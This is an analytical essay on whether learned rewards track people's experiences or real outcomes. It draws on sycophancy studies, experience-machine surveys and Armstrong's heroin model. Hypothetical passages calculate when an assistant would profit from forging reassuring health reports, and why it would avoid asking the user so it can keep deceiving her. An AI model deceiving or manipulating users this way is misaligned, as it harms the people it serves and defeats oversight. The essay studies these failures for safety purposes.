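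In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would probably help, since the pleasure of flattery fades and bad advice has consequences. But long-term satisfaction is still an experience, and the sister could be satisfied for years if nobody told her the truth about her brother.

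This is the only case here in which a developer trained a widely used product on real users' approval and then described what went wrong. It doesn't show why users approved. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice may have been fooled into believing it is good, or may just enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed only the new signal, so it is also uncertain how much the ratings contributed. And since the ratings measured approval, a model that learned to seek approval wasn't misinterpreting them.

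### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy persisted after the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophantic answers also made users trust the models more. If developers train on users' ratings, this trust could make the next model even more sycophantic.

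*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier tests recorded where sycophancy occurs but did not identify its cause. One proposed mechanism looks much like causal confusion. As *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises it, answers that endorse the user's view may tend to earn a high reward before RLHF begins. The reward model then rewards agreement itself, and training makes agreement more common.

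*Via Negativa* also argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers can't express everything people care about. That seems too strong, since Bharadwaj and colleagues halved the average gap between reward models and people by using further pairs of answers. Their reward models had favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, which suggests the models had copied a real human liking for agreement.

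A reward for agreement also differs from a reward for making people feel better, although the two often favour the same answer. Some chatbot users have developed delusions during long conversations. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote users' well-being, describes reports in which users were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them while the chatbot kept confirming their interpretation. A chatbot that valued their relief would have had a reason to suggest an ordinary explanation. These reports describe individual conversations, not experiments, but they are more consistent with a habit of agreeing than with a goal of producing pleasant experiences.

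Sycophancy may even begin before RLHF. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked it through saved versions of language models whose entire training process is public. The paper concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. Neither stage rewards a model for pleasing anyone. This finding is compatible with the claim that RLHF amplifies existing sycophancy, but it means that a sycophantic chatbot is not in itself evidence of a mistaken reward.

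Training can increase sycophancy even when it doesn't teach models to win approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer were 7.6 percentage points more likely to answer a question wrongly, and 11.0 points more likely when the user had stated a belief. Sycophancy accounts for only the difference of about 3.4 points, so most of the harm was a general loss of accuracy.

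The best-supported explanation across these cases is that the systems fooled their judges, as the robot hand and the booking chatbot did. The therapy chatbot and the GPT-4o update show what can happen when approval is part of the reward from the start. No study here isolates a reward based on people's experiences instead of outcomes. To do that, a study would need a learner that had access to the real outcome, received accurate judgements about it, and still came to value what the judges saw or felt.

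## What evidence could separate the two hypotheses before an AI can manipulate observations?

During the year of honest reports, the sister's decisions could not show whether she wanted her brother to be well or wanted to read that he was. Other decisions can help separate the two hypotheses even before an AI can manipulate what people observe, because people had to deal with hidden bad news and comforting lies long before there were AI systems. Such decisions are often informed choices, made by someone who knows that an appearance and the reality behind it differ. How much they reveal depends on whether the experience in question is an observation, a belief or a feeling.

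### Informed choices in ordinary life

Suppose the sister told her brother's doctors never to soften bad news when he fell ill. If she valued good reports in themselves, she would have asked for the opposite. The best reply for the experience hypothesis is that good reports would not comfort her if the doctors always gave them, because she would learn nothing from them. That reply works, but it replaces the claim that her reward depends on observations with the claim that it depends on her beliefs.

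The belief version is much harder to refute. Suppose her reward is ten times her confidence that her brother is well, minus effort. After a good report she is 90% sure, so her reward is 9. An independent scan would settle the question. There is a 90% chance that it makes her certain he is well, for a reward of 10, and a 10% chance that it shows he is ill. If he is ill, she can have him treated for 3 units of effort and be sure of his recovery, for a reward of 7. Her average reward with the scan, before the effort of getting it, is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 7 = 9.7$, so she would spend up to 0.7 units of effort on it. A sister who cared only about his health would spend the same amount, because the scan gives a 10% chance of finding an illness she can treat for a net gain of 7.

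The two match because of a general rule of probability. Before someone sees a piece of evidence, the confidence she expects to have afterwards equals the confidence she has now:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{well} \mid \text{evidence})\big] = P(\text{well})$$

A person who reasons correctly and remembers what she has done can expect to become more confident of a recovery only by making it more likely. So a sister who wants to be confident that her brother will recover and a sister who wants him to recover will make the same choice whenever they expect to keep track of the truth. Paying to verify good news therefore counts against the observation version but not against the belief version. If she would pay for the scan even when no treatment existed, neither simple hypothesis would explain it, though a dislike of uncertainty would.

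A choice can separate belief from outcome if the person making it expects to be mistaken afterwards, or to have no beliefs at all. Bequests are a familiar example. If a woman leaves money in trust for her brother's care, she will be dead when it pays for anything, so the experience hypothesis has to explain her choice by the satisfaction she gets now. The economist James Andreoni (1990) called the pleasure of giving a "warm glow". In his model a giver's utility is $U(x, G, g)$, where $x$ is what she spends on herself, $G$ is the total given to the cause and $g$ is her own gift. Someone who cares only about results responds to $G$, and the warm glow is the extra response to $g$. Most givers may have both motives, so evidence of a warm glow is not evidence that they are indifferent to results.

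The warm glow a woman gets from providing for her brother can explain why she signs a will that sets up a trust for him. It explains less easily why she spends an afternoon asking a lawyer which kind of trust is hardest for a dishonest trustee to empty. One could reply that she will enjoy the thought of the trust more if she believes it will last. But then her warm glow depends on what she believes will happen to her brother, and a learner can predict it only by working out which outcomes she cares about.

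The extreme version of this reply is that she always picks the plan she most enjoys contemplating when she chooses. No informed choice can refute that claim, because a plan to deceive her is unpleasant to contemplate even if it would be pleasant to undergo. But the claim adds a further step to the outcome hypothesis, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will give it less weight.

Wanting to know about a betrayal is a less clear case. Suppose the sister's husband had an affair that ended years ago, and she would rather be told, even though her experience would be better if she never heard of it. The experience hypothesis can best explain this as anticipated regret. She imagines finding out at sixty that half her marriage was a pretence, and wants to avoid that. This explanation is plausible as long as she might find out anyway, but it fails if she would still want to know after someone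 convinced her that the secret was otherwise safe. The outcome hypothesis also has trouble explaining her preference, because telling her doesn't undo the affair. She may want to decide whether to stay, or she may simply object to being deceived, which concerns how her beliefs relate to the world. A learner whose only candidates were "faithful husband" and "pleasant beliefs" couldn't represent her objection to being deceived.

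### The experience machine

Nozick's thought experiment describes a choice that, unlike most ordinary choices, the person knows would leave her with false beliefs. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who could stimulate someone's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the person enters for life and forgets having chosen to, so before entering she can expect to become confident of things she knows will be false.

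In the numerical model, a real success is worth 10, and a machine that supplies experiences $k$ times as good is worth $10wk$, where $w$ is the weight on experience. So a person who refuses the machine has a $w$ below $1/k$. Refusing a machine three times as pleasant as real life shows that $w$ is below $1/3$, while refusing one that is equally pleasant shows only that $w$ is below 1.

Several researchers have put versions of the choice to people. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year students Nozick's scenario and variants of it, including one in which they advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the scenario, asking students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation and to decide whether to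 leave it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the machine and reality equally enjoyable. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, surveyed online workers in the United States instead of students.

| Study | Choice | Participants | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Nozick's scenario | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, students | For a stranger who has lived half in a machine | 77 or 82 | 54.5% |
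| de Brigard | Already inside, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| de Brigard | Already inside, real life is in prison | 24 | 87% |
| de Brigard | Already inside, real life is as a millionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, online workers | For oneself | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, online workers | For oneself, after family and friends have entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |
| Rowland | For a stranger, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |

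De Brigard's percentages are as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported them. The sample size is uncertain because Rowland gives 82 and one of Weijers's own notes gives 77, which fits the percentage better.

Many people who refused the experience machine had not accepted the scenario. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students in Weijers's study who turned down Nozick's original machine rejected one of its conditions, for example by worrying that it would break down. Weijers judged that another 10% had imagined things the scenario didn't contain. Without these two groups, about 37 of the remaining 50 students, or 74%, refused the machine, so such responses enlarged the majority for reality but don't fully explain it. Löhr (2018) found similar failures to accept the scenario among 39% of the laypeople and 46% of the philosophers who chose reality.

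Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, is the more serious objection. Nearly all of De Brigard's students should have left for Monaco if they cared only about how life felt, and the prison should have deterred fewer of them if they cared only about reality. He concludes that people's reluctance to enter the machine is no evidence that they value contact with reality. A recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), adds risk aversion as another possible cause. Each of his groups had only 24 students, so the Monaco result is compatible with about 30% to 70% of a larger population choosing to leave. Rowland also points out that reversing the scenario turns the bias in the machine's favour rather than removing it.

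Weijers's variants give a rough idea of how much the status quo matters. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the scenario about the stranger than in Nozick's. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions accounted for 16 points, deciding for someone else for 12, and balancing the stranger's past between the machine and reality for 12. Even that last change is hard to count as evidence for the experience hypothesis, because people can like what is familiar without valuing it for being pleasant. And what people choose for a stranger gives an assistant little evidence about what the sister wants for herself.

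Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, notes that hedonists cite such results to deny that most people prefer reality. But hedonism is a theory about what is good for a person, and studies shaped by that question are less useful to a reward learner. Participants who refused the machine because of a husband, a son or other responsibilities are counted as having misunderstood the question, and several scenarios told people to ignore the effects on their families. Refusals for such reasons are the evidence needed to tell whether the sister cares about her brother.

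In the first version of the 2018 study, the machine offered more pleasure and improved copies of the people one loved, while reality offered the people themselves, and 58% chose reality. When family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, only 32% chose reality. The simplest reading is that about a quarter of people would give up pleasure for real relationships but not for reality alone. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, instead interprets the data as showing that people don't want to lose the experience of continuing their relationships. The further scenarios he offers in support, such as a world in which every other human is gone, are only thought experiments. The first version counts against his reading, because the machine there already supplied that experience and most people still chose reality.

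Rowland's result is the most lopsided, with 73 of 81 people choosing the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Participants could not answer "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked them to explain their choices and only one of the 73 expressed indifference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the boxes. The larger limitation is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality, so anyone who gives it the slightest weight would choose it. The study therefore excludes a $w$ of exactly 1 for most people but provides little evidence about whether $w$ is 0.1 or 0.9.

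Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how a person feels without changing what she perceives, so it tests the feeling version of the hypothesis. The sister might well take something to calm her but refuse a forged report. An assistant that grouped the two under "wants good experiences" would lose the distinction that matters most to her.

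A few people now face something like this choice in real life. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes interviews with 16 users of AI companions. One said that love needn't be limited to a real person. Another described how bad it felt when a reminder from the companion made them realise mid-conversation that they were talking to an AI. That distress fits both hypotheses, since the reminder spoils a pleasant experience and also reveals that a wanted outcome, a human partner, is missing. Four of the 16 had wondered whether they and their companion could one day share a reality, or firmly believed it, so not all of these choices were fully informed.

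### Questions a designer could ask

Engineers can ask the sister about cases in which reports don't match actual health, without waiting for her to draft a will. Some questions are far more informative than others. In the earlier example, choosing real treatment over a known forgery shifted the odds towards the outcome hypothesis by a factor of only about 8, because the two options look almost equally good to someone who wants reports.

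A better question sets the hypotheses directly against each other: "Would you rather he recovered while you went on reading that he was ill, or stayed ill while you read that he had recovered?" With equal effort, the first option is better by 10 on the outcome hypothesis and worse by 10 on the experience hypothesis. Under the same Boltzmann choice model, choosing it multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1/(1+e^{-10})}{1/(1+e^{10})} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

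That number isn't credible, because people misread questions and tick the wrong box. If 5% of answers were wrong, one answer could multiply the odds against the experience hypothesis by at most $0.95/0.05 = 19$. From even odds, that would lower the hypothesis's probability to 0.05. A second such answer, with an independent chance of error, would lower it to about 0.003. Asking twice in different words therefore gives stronger evidence than asking one perfectly designed question, provided the same misunderstanding doesn't affect both answers.

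The crossed question separates the pure hypotheses well but can't measure a small $w$ precisely, because a sister with $w = 0$ and a sister with $w = 0.2$ would both almost always choose the real recovery. Telling small weights apart requires a finely balanced question, such as whether she would give up 0.25 units of effort for reports that read better than the truth while his health stayed the same. She would agree 44% of the time if $w$ were 0 and 56% of the time if it were 0.05. At that rate, it takes about a hundred answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, and few people would answer that many questions.

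She could also say what she wants. "Never lie to me about him, whatever happens" covers forged reports, misleading summaries and tricks that no engineer has listed. It can convey how much she minds deception, which a learner can't infer from her choices between honest courses of care. But the learner needs a rule for interpreting speech, just as it needs one for interpreting choices. On the experience hypothesis, she might say this because she likes to think of herself as someone who faces facts. To rule that out, engineers have to assume that people usually mean such statements, which is another normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

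In the debate over the experience machine, the philosopher Basil Smith (2011) objected that people answering survey questions about imaginary cases are not really facing the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, because calm people judge better. Smith's objection is stronger when designing an AI assistant, because the assistant will act on a user's answer when she is really ill and may be frightened and exhausted. But an instruction she gave calmly may be exactly what she would want the assistant to follow then. The studies also show that wording strongly affects people's answers, so engineers should distrust any preference that appears in only one version of a question.

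People also differ, and averaging over them can be dangerous. Suppose a company surveyed its customers, got the same result as Weijers did with Nozick's scenario, and treated the 16% who would enter the machine as people who want only experiences. An assistant with no other information about the sister would give the experience hypothesis a probability of 0.16. That is more than three times the 0.05 threshold above which an assistant in the earlier model would add exaggerated reports to real treatment. On these figures, the assistant would lie to every customer, even though most want the truth. Unlike the customers who said they would enter the machine, the sister has not agreed to any deception.

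### When the AI changes the answer

All these methods assume that her preferences stay the same while the assistant studies them. In *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes an AI that can only choose whether to force heroin on a person. The person then reveals an attitude to the drug through one of five actions, from strongly seeking it to strongly avoiding it. Someone forced to take heroin will seek it more desperately, while someone who wasn't will moderately avoid it.

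The AI treats preferences as fixed facts that it cannot influence. It assumes that people are rational and starts out fairly sure that heroin is bad for them, so at first it leaves the person alone. Then it learns exactly how people behave when they are forced to take heroin and when they aren't. A rational person would behave in both of these ways only if they wanted heroin strongly when forced to take it and mildly preferred to avoid it otherwise. Satisfying the strong desire looks better than satisfying the mild one, so the AI forces the person to take heroin. It behaves worse after learning to predict people more accurately. Further observation can't correct it, because any behaviour looks rational under some sufficiently complicated preference. The AI would need to assume from the start that forcing someone to take heroin changes what they want.

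A commenter on the essay objects that this conclusion depends on an unstated assumption. The person never decides whether the AI administers the heroin, so subtracting 1,000 from every reward in the branch where it does would leave the person's behaviour unchanged but make the AI refrain. A reply concedes that desperate seeking might mean either that heroin is wonderful for an addict or that being without it is terrible. The objection is correct, and it weakens the claim that such an AI must manipulate people. But the data still don't determine whether the AI should administer the heroin, so its decision will depend on how the designers assumed the two branches compare.

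The sister's assistant could do something similar without a drug. Suppose its reports are honest, but each one gently reminds her that worrying helps nobody and that she has done enough. After a year, she tells it that she would rather not hear bad news. She knows what she is giving up, so a learner would count this as an informed choice that supports the experience hypothesis. Engineers could give more weight to what she said before the assistant arrived. But people who care for a sick relative do change their minds for good reasons, and a tired sister may sincerely want fewer updates. Deciding which influences on her were legitimate requires a judgement about manipulation that can't be read from her choices alone.

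### Acting before the question is settled

An assistant will usually have to act while some doubt remains. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the pure experience hypothesis, and $1 - p$ the probability it gives to the pure outcome hypothesis. In the earlier model, $p$ takes the place of $w$. If forged reports look three times as good as honest ones ($k = 3$), the assistant does better by adding forgery to treatment once $p$ is above 0.05.

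That calculation leaves out the cost of the lie itself. Suppose that, if the outcome hypothesis is true, being deceived costs the sister 5. Honest treatment is worth 7 on both hypotheses, while treatment with forgery is worth 26 on the experience hypothesis and now only $6 - 5 = 1$ on the outcome hypothesis. Adding the forgery therefore pays when

$$26p + 1(1-p) > 7, \quad\text{so}\quad 25p > 6 \quad\text{and}\quad p > \tfrac{6}{25} = 0.24.$$

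This is a large improvement. An assistant that took its probability of 0.16 from the company's survey would now be honest. For a general cost $c$ and a general $k$, the threshold is

$$p > \frac{1 + c}{10(k-1) + c}.$$

A penalty of 20 raises the threshold to 0.525 when $k = 3$. But if the assistant can make the reports look eleven times as good as honest ones, a penalty of 5 gives a threshold of only $6/105$, or about 0.06, which removes most of the protection. Teaching the assistant that she hates being lied to helps only if engineers also limit how much a flattering report can be worth.

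One might expect an uncertain assistant to ask her. At $p = 0.1$ and a cost of 5, it treats the brother honestly, for an expected payoff of 7. If it could learn which hypothesis was true, it would forge without treating with probability 0.1, for a payoff of 29, and treat honestly otherwise, for a payoff of 7. The average is $0.1 \times 29 + 0.9 \times 7 = 9.2$, so the answer would be worth 2.2 units of effort to it.

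A question about forged reports would put her on guard. If she responded by having her cousin check every report, the assistant could no longer forge them, and her answer would be of no use to it. At $p = 0.5$, the assistant does better by not asking. It expects $1 + 25 \times 0.5 = 13.5$ from treatment with forgery if it says nothing, but gets 7 if it asks and loses the ability to forge. The assistants that most need to ask therefore have the strongest reason not to, so the engineers should ask her the questions themselves before the assistant has access to her inbox.

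### Rewards based on the AI's own beliefs

Everitt and colleagues propose belief-based rewards for the agent with the taped-over camera. An agent that plans ahead summarises its past observations and actions in a belief state $B_t$, which it uses to predict what it will observe next. A belief-based reward function takes $B_t$ as its input instead of the latest observation, which is the usual input.

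After forging a report, the sister's assistant might be 99% sure that her brother is ill and 95% sure that she feels reassured, and be right about both. If its reward is ten times its confidence that he is well, the forgery earns 0.1. If its reward is ten times its confidence that she feels reassured, the forgery earns 9.5. A belief-based reward protects against the agent's own false beliefs, but here the only false belief is the sister's. When the learned target is her experience, giving her that false belief really does achieve the target. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward.

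Even with her brother's health as the target, the method needs a reward function that can read the agent's beliefs, which is difficult because the way a system encodes them can change with further training. In their example, one version of a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), so a fixed reward function would encourage opposite behaviour in the two. They also show that a suitably designed agent has no incentive to alter its own predictive model, assuming the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

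The belief state must also include the brother's health. Learning to predict future observations encourages a system to represent his health only if some of those observations could reveal it. If the assistant only ever receives the text of reports, it may have no belief about him for the reward function to evaluate. Everitt and colleagues suggest paying reward only when the agent's history makes it clear that the task is complete. Under that rule, the assistant would have an incentive to send an independent doctor to examine him, as long as its reward function defined the task as his recovery and not her relief.
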